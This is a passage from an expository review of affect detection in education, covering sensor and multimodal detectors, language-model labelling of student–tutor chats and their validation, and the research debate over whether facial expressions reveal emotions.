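D'Mello and Booth give several possible reasons. The sensors took readings about once a second, but participants reported their feelings only once a day, and the typical Tesserae participant answered two hours after the survey arrived. Strong feelings were also rare, with considerable stress reported only 5% of the time. Cheap sensors are less reliable when people move. A review of 18 studies found that wearable light sensors matched medical-grade measurements of the variation in time between heartbeats very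 well at rest, but less well as activity increased. The teams also used the same model whether someone was working, sleeping or exercising, although the link between the body's signals and feelings probably depends on what a person is doing.

Some of these problems would be smaller in school, because students in a lesson are mostly sitting down and doing similar work, and an observer can label their emotions every few minutes. D'Mello and Booth also distinguish classrooms from unrestricted daily life. The MOSAIC results are therefore weak evidence against using a sensor during a single lesson, but strong evidence against giving students wristbands to track their feelings all day. They are also a reason to distrust the high figures in earlier studies, because MOSAIC tested its detectors on new people and did not let the teams evaluate their own detectors.

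### Combining signals

A lowered brow might mean that a student is confused or squinting at something far away. If the log shows three wrong answers in a row, confusion becomes more likely. This is the main argument for combining signals, or *multimodal* detection. A second signal can also fill in when the first is missing.

Designers commonly combine signals in one of two ways. In *feature-level fusion*, they put measurements from every signal into one list and train a single detector on it. In *decision-level fusion*, each signal has its own detector, and another program learns how much weight to give each detector's output.

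D'Mello and Kory (2015), in *A Review and Meta-Analysis of Multimodal Affect Detection Systems*, compared 90 systems that combined signals with the best single signal from the same study. The combined system was more accurate in 85% of cases, by an average of 9.83%. The median was 6.60%, so a few large gains pulled up the average. The gain was 12.7% for acted emotions but only 4.59% for naturally occurring ones.

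The smaller figure is the relevant one for schools. The difference may arise because actors deliberately express an emotion with both the face and the voice, whereas a frustrated student may sit still and say nothing. About 52% of the systems used acted emotions, and 62% were tested on the same people they were trained on, so the overall average is a poor guide to how a detector would perform with a new class. The systems also date from 2004 to 2013, before most of the neural networks described above.

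Combining signals also brought modest gains in tutoring. Bosch and colleagues report that D'Mello and colleagues combined dialogue, body movements and hand-coded facial expressions from students using AutoTutor. When emotions were labelled at fixed 20-second intervals, the average kappa rose from 0.22 for the best single signal to 0.29 for the combined signals. When labellers chose the moments themselves, it rose only from 0.37 to 0.39. A second signal seems to have helped more at ordinary moments, when the face shows little, but even the combined kappa was low.

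The biggest gain Bosch and colleagues describe came from adding dialogue. Grafsgaard and colleagues studied students who worked with human tutors through a computer, and tried to predict how frustrated each student would say they had been during the session. The best single signal explained none of the variation. The student's face and actions together explained 13%, and adding dialogue raised this to 52%. These predictions were for whole sessions, so a tutor could not use them to decide when to step in.

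Different signals can also conflict. *Exploring confusion and frustration non linear dynamical systems* examined which basic emotions face-reading software detected when click-based detectors for Betty's Brain indicated confusion or frustration. It found no simple match. The relationship between confusion or frustration and learning depended on the accompanying facial expression, and the study concludes that these patterns are not yet fully understood. A system that uses facial expressions only to confirm click-based detections would lose this information.

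### Accuracy and coverage in a classroom

Signals are harder to combine in a real classroom because they are often missing. Bosch and colleagues mention an earlier study in computer classrooms that used logs, cameras, posture, skin conductance and mouse sensors. So much data was missing that the researchers had only 20 to 36 cases for each model, and they did not test the models on separate data.

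Bosch and colleagues therefore measured *availability*, the share of observations for which a detector could give an answer, as well as accuracy. They used the Physics Playground recordings described earlier, with 1,838 BROMP observations. The face software could read the student's face in only 65% of them, because students moved, covered their faces or sat in poor light. The game's log had usable data for 94%, and was empty when students were, for example, watching an instructional video or choosing a level.

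The log detector used 113 features, including the number of ramps and other objects drawn, the time taken on a level and the trophies won. The features covered the 20 seconds before each observation, a longer window than the face detector used, because students click only occasionally. The researchers first compared the detectors on observations that had both signals.

| State | Face only (AUC) | Log only | Feature-level fusion | Decision-level fusion |
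|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boredom | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Confusion | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Delight | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Frustration | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Adding log data to facial data made almost no difference to detection on average. Only the detection of confusion improved noticeably, and because observers recorded confusion in about 2% of observations, that result probably rests on fewer than 30 cases. Log data alone did no better than chance at detecting engaged concentration, the state observers recorded most often.

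The log was more useful when face data was missing. Bosch and colleagues built a decision-level detector that gave an answer whenever it had at least one signal and treated a missing signal as a neutral 0.5. It covered 98% of observations, with an average AUC of about 0.64, which they describe as close to the face detector's.

The average combines two kinds of observation with very different results. The combined detector's average AUC was 0.69 when the software could read the student's face, but 0.58 in the roughly 595 cases, about a third of the total, where it had only the log. Most of the extra coverage therefore consists of answers that are only a little better than guesses. If a teacher's screen showed every answer with the same confidence, the teacher could not tell which students' faces the software had been able to read.

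## Reading learners' words with language models

Students who type or talk to a tutor provide words as well as clicks, and words can state a feeling directly. But few messages in a lesson are as explicit as "I'm completely lost". A student who asks "Why doesn't this print?" could be curious, confused or furious.

### From dialogue features to prompts

Early programs inferred emotion from features of the conversation rather than from the emotional meaning of learners' words. In 2008, AutoTutor's researchers trained classifiers on features such as the length of an answer and how well it matched the expected answer. The best classifier distinguished among boredom, confusion, flow, frustration and neutral with 42% accuracy, against 20% by chance. Without neutral, its accuracy was 54%, against 25% by chance.

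Telling one state apart from neutral was easier, with best accuracies of 68% for confusion, 69% for boredom, 71% for flow and 78% for frustration, against 50% by chance. Dialogue gave some evidence of frustration, which McDaniel and colleagues could not detect from the face at all with their formula. But these are peak results, and the chance levels assume that every state is equally common, which is not true of a lesson. The classifiers also matched the trained judges' labels better than the learners' own.

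A large language model can classify students' messages without hand-built features or labelled lessons. A researcher writes a *prompt* that defines the categories, specifies the answer format and sometimes includes a few worked examples. For each message, a program sends the model the prompt, the message and usually the conversation before it, and the model returns a label.

The wording of a prompt can change how a language model labels students' feelings. Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, labelled chats between undergraduates and an AI tutor for discrete mathematics. Their original prompt treated "I don't know" as a possible sign of frustration, but their human coders had counted it as engagement, because a student who admits confusion is still working on the problem. An AI coding agent rewrote the rule to match the coders, and kappa for that part of the labelling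 rose from 0.64 to 0.73 on the same messages.

Revising a prompt can also fit it too closely to the examples used. In a later experiment, three coding agents revised their prompts against 80 labelled sessions until kappa reached 0.91 to 0.93. On sessions held back from the revision, the best agent's prompt scored 0.78. Chen and colleagues compare this with a kappa of 0.78 between their human coders, but that figure is for only one of the three things they labelled, and the coders' overall kappa was 0.89.

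### Merging three models' answers

*Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student–AI Tutor Dialogues* (Zhang, Alghowinem and Breazeal, 2025) used three language models together to study students' conversations with PyTutor, a programming tutor built on GPT-4o that gives hints but not complete solutions. Over two semesters, 261 undergraduates used the tutor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Georgia State University and Quinsigamond Community College.

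The researchers sent every message to Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same prompt. Each model listed up to five emotions in order, in its own words. It also rated the message from 1 to 9 for valence, arousal and "learning-helpfulness", meaning how far the message advanced the student's understanding. A program then merged the answers in three steps.

1. Within each model's answer, ratings for higher-ranked emotions count for more. With $K$ emotions, the one at rank $r$ gets a weight proportional to $K - r + 1$. If a model lists confusion with a valence of 4 and then frustration with a valence of 2, the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, and the model's valence for the message is 3.3.
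2. The program averages the three models' ratings.
3. The emotion that the most models listed becomes the label for the message.

The models choose their own words, so the vote can count similar feelings separately, such as when one model writes "confusion" and another "puzzlement". Ties are also likely, since all three models may list both confusion and frustration. Under the published rule, the label with the higher average valence wins a tie, but that average is a single number for the whole message, so it cannot break the tie. The tie then goes to the label that comes first alphabetically, which puts confusion ahead of frustration. If the researchers actually used a separate valence for each label, ties went to the more pleasant emotion, which would usually be confusion again.

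### What the PyTutor labels show

The merged labels were neutral for 46% of student messages, confusion for 22%, curiosity for 16%, frustration for 9% and anxiety for 0.4%. Zhang and colleagues describe these as results for 16,986 student turns, but that total includes the tutor's turns. The 1,891 messages labelled as confused are 22.15% of about 8,500, so the results cover about half the stated number. They also lean towards heavy users, since the mean number of turns per learner was 65, counting the tutor's, while the median was 16.

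According to the paper's abstract, students "typically report mildly positive affect", but the models inferred how the students felt, and nobody asked them. The ratings do not support "mildly positive" either. The median valence was 5, the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 9, and the middle half of the ratings ran from 4 to 5. About three-quarters of the messages scored at or below the midpoint, so the typical message was neutral or slightly unpleasant.

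The same problem affects the findings about how feelings change. The researchers split the messages into thirds by valence and called them negative, neutral and positive. Since so few messages scored above 5, the "positive" third must start at about the midpoint. Zhang and colleagues report that a neutral message was more likely to be followed by a positive one (38%) than a negative one (33%). But their transition probabilities imply that, over a long conversation, about 43% of messages would be positive and 34% negative. Positive messages were therefore slightly less common after a neutral message than overall, which gives little support to the paper's suggestion that tutors should intervene at neutral moments.

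No person labelled any of the messages for comparison. Zhang and colleagues call this their most important limitation, describe the scores as proxies and rule out using them for high-stakes decisions without human review.

### How shared errors produce agreement

Researchers combine several models in the hope that one model's mistakes will cancel another's. This works if the mistakes are unrelated. Suppose three models each decide correctly 80% of the time whether a message shows confusion. If their errors are independent, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is no more accurate than a single model.

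Any two of the independent models give the same answer 68% of the time, while the models with identical errors always agree. Someone who saw only the models' answers would trust the less accurate group more because its models agree more often.

Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Validity*, tested whether this happens with real tutoring. Two researchers separately labelled why the student had gone wrong in each of 100 responses from transcripts of online mathematics lessons. The labels were uncertainty, using numbers from another problem, choosing the wrong operation, a gap in understanding, a slip in carrying out the right method, and too little information in the transcript to tell. The researchers then settled their 29 disagreements by discussion to make a reference set.

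GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 5 labelled the same responses. Each model received the full definitions, the preceding dialogue and 17 worked examples. Each answered three times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

| Comparison | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| The two human raters, before discussion | 0.59 |
| Each model and the human reference | 0.52 to 0.60 |
| Majority vote of the three models and the human reference | 0.57 |
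| Each model and another model | 0.76 to 0.78 |

The vote did no better than the best single model, as one would expect if the models shared many of their errors. They did share a tendency to blame a gap in understanding, which was their most common mistake when the human reference gave any other reason. In the human reference, 21 responses had too little information to diagnose, but each model found only 9 or 10. In one case, the student correctly stated two division facts before the recording became unclear and the final answer was lost, yet all three models diagnosed a gap in understanding.

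The models agreed with the reference about as well as the human raters agreed with each other, but this comparison overstates how well the models did. The raters agreed on 71 of the 100 responses before discussing them. If discussion usually settled a dispute in favour of one rater, each rater's original labels would match the reference on roughly 85 responses. The models' kappas suggest that they matched it on considerably fewer, although the raters have an advantage because the reference came from their own judgements.

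The newer Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.59 against the reference at its highest reasoning setting, almost the same as Gemini 3.5 Flash. This makes it less likely that the PyTutor labels are unreliable only because old models produced them.

Cohn and colleagues did not study emotions, so their kappas and the models' bias towards gaps in understanding cannot be applied directly to confusion or frustration. They also chose many of their 100 responses because the reasons were hard to distinguish. Their result does apply to the method used by Zhang and colleagues, who also asked models from the same three companies to infer something unseen from a transcript and merged the answers. Zhang and colleagues allowed the label "neutral", but that label describes how the student feels and does not mean "cannot tell". Human labellers agree even less about emotions at ordinary moments, so fewer cases can probably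 be decided from the transcript.

### Checked and unchecked labels

Unchecked emotion labels can often be wrong. *Recognising Emotions in Chatbot–Learner Dialogues in Educational Robotics* (Plintz, Morano and colleagues, 2026) studied a chatbot for Italian robotics lessons, using a smaller Italian language model that chose among eight emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. The researchers gave the model 120 examples that a chatbot had written and an expert had checked. On a public set of Italian social media posts, the model's first choice was right 54.6% of the time.

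The researchers then ran the model on 202 sets of student messages from the robotics lessons, and it labelled 69.3% of them as fear. The messages included "perché non si muove" ("why isn't it moving"). The model's confidence was always between 10% and 19%, while an even split among the eight emotions would give each one 12.5%. The eight emotions did not include confusion, which would have been the natural choice for a student whose robot had stopped.

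Plintz and colleagues acknowledge the low confidence and the lack of human labels, and recommend using the model's labels to inform tutors, not to trigger automatic responses. Yet they also interpret the fear labels as evidence of real struggle and link them to Pekrun's account of students who feel little control. That account connects fear to difficulty, but it cannot confirm that these students were afraid.

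Other researchers skip the human check because their datasets are so large. *AI in the Wild* (2026), a large analysis of college students' chats with AI, did not measure how closely the model's labels agreed with human ones and lists this as a limitation.

Researchers can check a model's labels on a sample instead of the whole collection. In *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026), a model labelled a sample of tutoring dialogue for features such as the type of student message and the tutor's response. Two people reviewed every label and replaced the ones they thought wrong. The researchers then ran the model on the sample again and found average kappas of 0.79 to 0.84 against the corrected labels, before applying it to all 1,260 sessions. The reviewers could see the model's label before deciding, which makes agreement easier, as it did when DAiSEE's checkers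 saw each label.

Another way to look for mistakes is to ask the model to explain each label. Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, did this for labels of teachers' classroom talk. The explanations for wrong labels were five times more likely to rely on words such as "might" and "could". A program trained on the explanations picked out wrong labels with an F1 of 0.83. People still had to verify the labels used to train it, so it reduces the human work without removing it.

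Students can check the labels too. In *When Youth Enter The Chat* (2026), researchers showed school students how a model had classified their own talk in mathematics lessons. The students generally agreed with the labels, but they disputed some lines marked off-task and argued that more kinds of talk should count as mathematical. They could also explain what they had meant, which an outside reader of the transcript could not.

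### Comparing models with what people say they feel

A direct test of a system like PyTutor's would compare the model's labels with students' own reports of what they felt during a tutoring chat. Some studies outside education have made this kind of comparison for written text. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own posts, and six human readers and five language models then labelled the same posts. The kappas against the writers' labels ranged from 0 to 0.45 across emotions. The models did better than the human readers on most emotions, so low agreement with the writer is not unique to software. The models also agreed with one another more than the human readers did.

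Some feelings may barely show in text. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, people sometimes reported annoyance for messages that outside readers labelled neutral. An irritated student who types a plain, polite question would produce the same mismatch.

Language models may read a person's feelings better when the subject matters more to that person. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) tested speech and text models on 273 recorded monologues whose speakers had rated their own feelings straight afterwards. On a measure where 1 is a perfect match with the speakers' ratings and 0 is no match, the models scored close to 0 for arousal, and most scored about 0.3 for valence. On the monologues of greatest personal significance, gpt-oss-20B, an open language model, reached 0.8 for valence, but on the least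 significant ones it scored near 0. The same model had rated the significance, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings by hand. If the pattern holds for students, a model would read the feeling in an upset message about failing a course much better than in a routine question about a line of code, and routine questions are most of what a tutor receives.

Voice adds pitch, loudness and rhythm to the words. *Towards knowing students' emotional states from their voices while interacting with teachers* (Nguyen, Hasnine and Ueda, 2025) describes a system for online lessons in which students have their cameras off. It analyses the sound, transcribes the speech, and combines the two into an emotion and an engagement score. Its categories are basic emotions and neutral, without boredom or confusion, and the researchers do not report its accuracy.

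Among studies from 2026, *Detecting Self-Reported Cognitive-Affective States in Collaborative Problem Solving* (Venkatesha, Anindho and Blanchard, 2026) comes closest to a test against learners' own reports, though it used conversation between people rather than a tutoring chat, and trained classifiers rather than a prompted model. Twenty-seven adults in groups of three worked out the weights of some blocks with a balance scale. Each then watched the recording alone and marked the moments when they had felt one of seven states. The researchers trained the classifiers on the sound of the voice, the words, or both, and tested them on groups left out of the training.

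| State | Best AUC | Moments marked |
|---|---|---|
| Disengaged | 0.62 | 15 to 21 |
| Optimistic | 0.61 | 73 to 90 |
| Curious | 0.60 | 42 to 54 |
| Confused | 0.57 | 57 to 59 |

Frustration scored 0.63, but that score is based on 16 moments and could easily be due to chance, as could the scores for surprise and feeling conflicted. The four scores in the table were statistically significant in the researchers' test, but each is the best of 12 combinations of signal and time window, and the p-value for confusion was 0.049, just under the threshold of 0.05. Adding voice to words did not improve results on average.

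Learners' words may show little of what they feel. At one moment that a participant marked as frustrating, the group had just tried a weight of 40 on the scale, and the talk was "Okay, incorrect. So it is 50."

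## Whether outward signs reveal what a learner feels

A frustrated person and a calm one may both say "Okay, incorrect" in a flat voice. Frowns, long pauses and fast pulses are just as ambiguous. Yet every detector infers the learner's state from signs it can record.

### From sign to state

Psychologists call inferring a feeling from an outward sign a *reverse inference*, because it runs backwards from an effect to its supposed cause. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) defines it as P(state | sign), the probability that someone is in a state given that they show the sign. Research on emotion more often measures P(sign | state), how often people in the state show the sign, and the two probabilities can be very different.

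A learner's state can be inferred from a sign only if the sign appears regularly in that state and rarely outside it. Barrett and colleagues call these conditions *reliability* and *specificity*, although reliability usually means that repeated measurements agree. An invented class shows why specificity matters. Its students are confused in 50 of 1,000 moments and concentrating in 700, and some of them frown in each state.

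| State | Moments | Share with a frown | Frowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confused | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Concentrating | 700 | 10% | 70 |
| Anything else | 250 | 2% | 5 |

The chance that a frowning student is confused is the number of confused frowns divided by the number of all frowns:

$$P(confused \mid frown) = \frac{30}{30 + 70 + 5} \approx 0.29$$

A frown raises the chance of confusion from 5% to 29%, so it is evidence of confusion, but a detector that reported confusion at every frown would be wrong seven times in ten. If concentrating students never frowned, the detector would be right 86% of the time. More frequent frowning by confused students would help much less. Even if they frowned in every confused moment, only 40% of frowns would mean confusion, because students concentrate so often that frowning in a small share of those moments produces many frowns.

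Barrett and colleagues add two more conditions. The first, which they call generalisability, is that the link between sign and state should hold across people, situations and cultures. The second is validity, which means there must be good reason to believe that the people in the studies really were in that state.

### How often feelings show on the face

The Association for Psychological Science commissioned the 2019 review from five scientists with different theoretical views. They spent two years reviewing more than 1,000 studies, focusing on Ekman's six basic emotions. They were testing what they call the common view, that each of these emotions has its own facial expression by which other people can recognize it.

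Their main figures on spontaneous expressions came from a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In a typical experiment, researchers show people something meant to cause an emotion, such as a film clip, ask them what they feel and code how their faces move. On average, people made the predicted face in 19% of emotional episodes, and averages for individual emotions ranged from 15% to 25%. The correlation between the intensity of the expression and the measure of emotion averaged 0.32.

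Anger is the usual example, but estimates of how often angry people scowl vary. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett put it at about 25% of the time. Northeastern Global News' *Do not rely on facial expressions for how people are feeling* gives 30%, and Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* gives about 35%, including partial scowls. Different definitions of a scowl probably explain part of the variation. A later meta-analysis, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), found an average co-occurrence of 0.13 between six emotions and their full predicted expressions, and 0.23 when partial expressions also counted.

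Low figures like these don't prove that a scowl is no evidence of anger, though they are often quoted as if they did. If people scowled in a quarter of their angry moments and at no other time, every scowl would indicate anger, and software would miss three angry moments in four. The figures leave out how often people scowl when they are not angry, and Barrett and colleagues found that most studies don't report this. So for most faces and feelings, nobody can work out P(state | sign) from the published research.

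Many outward signs can appear without the expected state. Barrett and colleagues list confusion and concentration among the reasons people scowl. They also discuss the *Duchenne smile*, which raises the cheeks and wrinkles the corners of the eyes. Many psychologists have taken it as a mark of real happiness, but people can produce it on purpose when they are not happy. In a field study of judo winners, only 8 of 55 produced one after their victory, and all eight were interacting with someone at the time. In a second study, 25 of 119 winners produced one.

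Children learn early to control their facial expressions. In one experiment, an adult promised preschool children a reward, then gave them broken sunglasses in beautiful wrapping. The children smiled and said thank you, but they also looked down, slumped their shoulders and made negative remarks about the gift. A pupil who finds an exercise humiliating has similar reasons to smile when a teacher is near.

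Acted faces fit the theory better than spontaneous ones. Barrett and colleagues found moderate to strong evidence of a common pose for anger, fear and surprise when researchers asked students in several countries to pose emotions. But people who pose an emotion may be showing what they believe it looks like. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed written scenarios for 13 kinds of emotion. Only fear, happiness and surprise had facial movements that were moderately reliable and specific. A separate group of people rated the emotions in the photographs, and their ratings changed when they could also read the scenario.

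The evidence is thinner still for the states that matter most in class. Barrett and colleagues found too few studies of spontaneous expressions outside the six emotions to conclude how regularly other states show on the face or how specific the signs are. Work on learners' action units helps a little. The AutoTutor coding, for example, linked a lowered brow to confusion, but it used moments that trained judges had already agreed looked confused.

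### Expressions in other cultures

If evolution gave each emotion its own expression, people everywhere should make and recognise the same expressions, even if they have seen few Western films and photographs. Ekman tested this with the Fore people of Papua New Guinea. He read them short stories about emotional events and asked them to show how their faces would look in each situation. He then showed recordings of nine of the participants to 34 American students, who chose among six emotion words.

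*Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* describes the American students' recognition of the faces as highly accurate, and many researchers took this result as evidence that expressions are universal. Barrett and colleagues give more mixed figures. The students identified 73% of the happy faces, 68% of the sad, 51% of the angry and 46% of the disgusted, but only 27% of the surprised and 18% of the fearful. Guessing among six words would be right 17% of the time.

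The Fore were also posing their expressions. The 2019 review found no study that had measured how people in remote, small-scale societies moved their faces during real emotions. In nearly all the cross-cultural work, people interpret faces, usually in photographs.

The emotion people see in a face depends partly on how researchers ask about it. If viewers must match a scowling face to one of six emotion words, most choose anger. They cannot choose "determined" or "puzzled", although people do choose these words when they fit a story told with the face. Agreement falls when people use their own words. Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania called scowling faces angry 65% of the time, but they often used the same word for frowning, nose-wrinkling and gasping faces. Some described what a person was doing, such as looking, rather than feeling.

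The face that Western textbooks give for fear, with wide eyes and an open mouth, has fared worst in tests across cultures. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw it as a threat to attack. Of 27 Hadza who had minimal contact with other cultures, only 12 reliably matched it to a story about fear. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* concludes that there is little evidence of universal emotion perception, and that people use what they have learned from their culture to interpret faces.

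People in more industrialised societies seem to agree more about what facial expressions mean. *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* covers six countries and four languages, and found 12 kinds of expression, including boredom and concentration, that viewers in all six countries categorised with equivalent words. The result for confusion was similar but not statistically significant in Ethiopia. This supports the idea that people share an understanding of a bored-looking face, but it doesn't show that people who look bored are bored.

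### Replies from basic-emotion researchers

The strongest defenders of a link between emotions and facial expressions no longer claim that each emotion has one fixed face. In the *basic emotion* approach, which Ekman founded, expressions vary around a typical pattern, or prototype. People may add movements, leave some out, or hide the expression because their culture disapproves of it. Barrett and colleagues quote Keltner and Cordaro, two leading researchers in this tradition, as accepting that no set of muscle movements goes with every experience of an emotion. The dispute is about how strong the link is and why it varies.

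Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) replied to Durán and Fernández-Dols in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*. They accepted the numbers but rejected the conclusion, arguing that the association was up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also argued that it would have been larger if Durán and Fernández-Dols had not excluded some studies from their main analyses, including those that compared the same person at different times and those that measured amusement as a form of happiness.

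Both sides have a point, because they are using the same numbers to answer different questions. A correlation of 0.30, the average in the 2021 meta-analysis, is substantial evidence for the theory that feelings affect faces. But the intensity of the expression accounts for about 9% of the variation in the intensity of the feeling. If both follow a bell curve, a person whose expression is stronger than average has a stronger feeling than average about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That is far too unreliable for a teacher to judge what one pupil feels.

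Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues (2021), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to identify 16 kinds of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries, along with the contexts in which they appeared, such as weddings and sports competitions. Each expression was associated with its own set of contexts, and 70% of these associations held across 12 regions of the world.

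The study's result is hard to explain if expressions are purely local customs, and the study used faces from ordinary life instead of posed photographs. But it linked expressions to situations and never asked the people in the videos what they felt. A smile at a wedding may express joy, politeness or relief. The study also suggests that knowing the context is valuable, which is a problem for software that analyzes only the face.

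*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, a later study from the same line of research, recorded 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 evocative videos, mostly in North America, Europe and Japan, and compared them with what participants said they had felt. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of reported experience. People in different cultures moved their faces in similar ways, though often with different intensity in Japan.

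This study is probably the best evidence that faces carry information about many feelings, not just six. It also found "massive individual differences in experience", and facial expressions can predict feelings across thousands of people but still be a poor guide to what any one of them feels. The researchers chose videos that would provoke feelings. A fractions worksheet provokes weaker ones, and the learner is usually looking at the worksheet rather than reacting to a scene.

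### Constructed emotion and the 2026 exchanges

Barrett's own explanation for the variation is the *theory of constructed emotion*, which holds that the brain constructs each emotion in the moment from bodily sensations, the situation and past experience. On this view, "anger" is a name people learn for a varied collection of episodes. One angry pupil may scowl, another may laugh and a third may go quiet, and none of these is a distorted version of a standard angry face.

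Basic-emotion researchers can explain the same variation by saying that people conceal or adapt an underlying expression, which is one reason more experiments have not settled the argument. Barrett and Theriault (2025), in *What's Real?*, trace the deadlock to incompatible assumptions about what an emotion is. One tradition treats each emotion as a distinct type with very similar instances, and the other treats it as a population of diverse instances. When an experiment fails to find the expected facial expression, a researcher from the first tradition may dismiss the result as a flaw in the experiment, while one from the second will see it as a finding about context.

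According to Barrett's latest statements, machine learning has not settled the argument over whether outward signs reveal feelings either. *AI can read your face. But are your feelings an open book?* (Northeastern Global News, 30 November 2026) presents her case and recalls that in 2005 emotion-recognition software rated the Mona Lisa as 83% happy, 9% disgusted, 6% fearful and 2% angry. A painting has no feelings, so those percentages can only describe how much the picture resembles other pictures that people have labelled.

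In a review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Barrett and colleagues examined machine-learning studies from both camps and found that the models had reproduced the assumptions and examples that researchers had built into them, according to InternetUA's *Від усмішки Мони Лізи до судових вироків* (2026). They recommend testing the same varied data under competing theories and adding voice, words and context.

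That criticism is fair for most classroom systems, whose designers choose the categories before collecting any data. It is weaker against studies that compare a model's output with people's own reports, since the reports can contradict the output.

*Appraisal theory*, a third theory, may suit education better than either of the main ones. It holds that a person's judgements of a situation, such as whether it is new or gets in the way of a goal, directly produce particular facial movements. *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference* (Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which viewers infer these judgements from the face before they name an emotion. If this is right, a lowered brow might show that a student has met an obstacle, and software could report that without deciding between confusion, frustration and hard thinking. The judgement would also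 be close to what Pekrun's questionnaires ask about.

### What would count as validation

A school that cannot wait for psychologists to agree on what emotions are can still ask whether a particular detector measures the emotion it is meant to. Barrett and colleagues explain that no single test can answer this, because scientists have found no pattern of heart rate, skin conductance or brain activity that reliably identifies one emotion. In anger, for example, blood pressure may rise, fall or stay the same. Researchers therefore have to rely on somebody's judgement of what a person feels, and the case for a detector needs several kinds of evidence with different weaknesses.

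A detector should agree with what learners report at about the same moment, even for learners it was not trained on. Perfect agreement is not a reasonable target, because self-reports contain errors too. If students' reports had a reliability of 0.6, even a flawless measure of their feelings would correlate with them at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.6. But a detector that hardly agrees with self-reports needs some other justification for labels like "bored". The observer-trained boredom detector for the Crystal Island game is one example, since its output was almost unrelated to that of the detector trained on pupils' reports.

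A confusion detector has to distinguish confusion from concentration and frustration, the states most easily mistaken for it. Its overall score can be high even if it fails to do this, because AUC against a mixture of other states is the average of the AUCs against each one, weighted by how common each state is. Suppose a detector separates confusion from smiling, chatting and staring out of the window with an AUC of 0.95, but cannot separate it from concentration at all, with an AUC of 0.5. If concentration makes up a tenth of the other moments in a test, the detector scores 0.91. If it makes up seven-tenths, as it might in a real lesson, the same detector scores 0.64.

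Test designers can unintentionally build in the assumption that facial signs reveal a particular feeling. Most of the "not confused" clips in ConfusionBench were included because they show none of the facial signs on its list, which leaves out many frowning students who were only thinking. Infant researchers made a similar mistake. In one experiment, they gave babies a cookie, took it away, and interpreted the babies' scowls as anger. The same group later concluded that these facial movements went with distress in general.

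A reading should be stable, changing when the student's feeling changes but not when something irrelevant does, such as the lighting, the student's seat or the software version. Researchers can test whether irrelevant changes affect the reading by repeating a measurement on the same recording or filming the same lesson from two cameras. They can test whether the reading follows the feeling by comparing moments when the same student reports different feelings. GPT-4o gave different answers to identical questions about the same picture, and a school that took only one reading would never notice this instability.

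If boredom and concentration affect learning, measurements of them should predict how much students learn. This evidence needs the most care to interpret, because a detector can predict learning for reasons unrelated to emotion. A valid detector can also fail to predict learning, for example in a class where the strongest students are bored because the work is too easy.

### Predictions from a year of readings

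Affect detectors also have their best results in predicting outcomes. In *Affective States and State Tests* (2013), Pardos, Baker and colleagues applied click-based detectors to two years of data from ASSISTments. For each student action, the detectors estimated the probabilities of boredom, engaged concentration, confusion, frustration, being off task and gaming the system. The researchers then compared these estimates with the state mathematics test scores of 1,393 eighth-graders.

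Students who seemed bored while solving problems tended to get lower scores, and those who seemed to be concentrating got higher ones. A model that combined emotions, disengaged behaviour and performance in the software correlated highly with test scores. More surprisingly, boredom and confusion went with higher scores when they occurred while the software was guiding students through a problem step by step. Frustration also went with higher scores. Perhaps the students who got frustrated were those who cared, but a detector that mistook persistence for frustration would give the same result.

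*Predicting College Enrollment from Student Interaction with an Intelligent Tutoring System in Middle School* (2013), by San Pedro, Baker and colleagues, used similar detectors on 3,747 middle-school students in New England and checked who later went to college. The model's AUC was 0.69, which is impressive for a prediction made years ahead from records of mathematics homework and classwork. The researchers argued that teachers could act on signs of disengagement more easily than on a family's income.

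These results are surprising at first, since the single readings behind them are weak. Averaging explains how weak readings can give useful predictions. If $r$ is the correlation between any two single readings of the same student, the reliability of an average of $k$ readings is

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

If $r$ is 0.05, one reading barely predicts the next, but the average of 200 readings has a reliability of 0.91 because random errors cancel out. A year of schoolwork supplies thousands of readings. Averaging doesn't make any single reading more reliable, however, and a teacher who gets an alert during a lesson has only that one reading.

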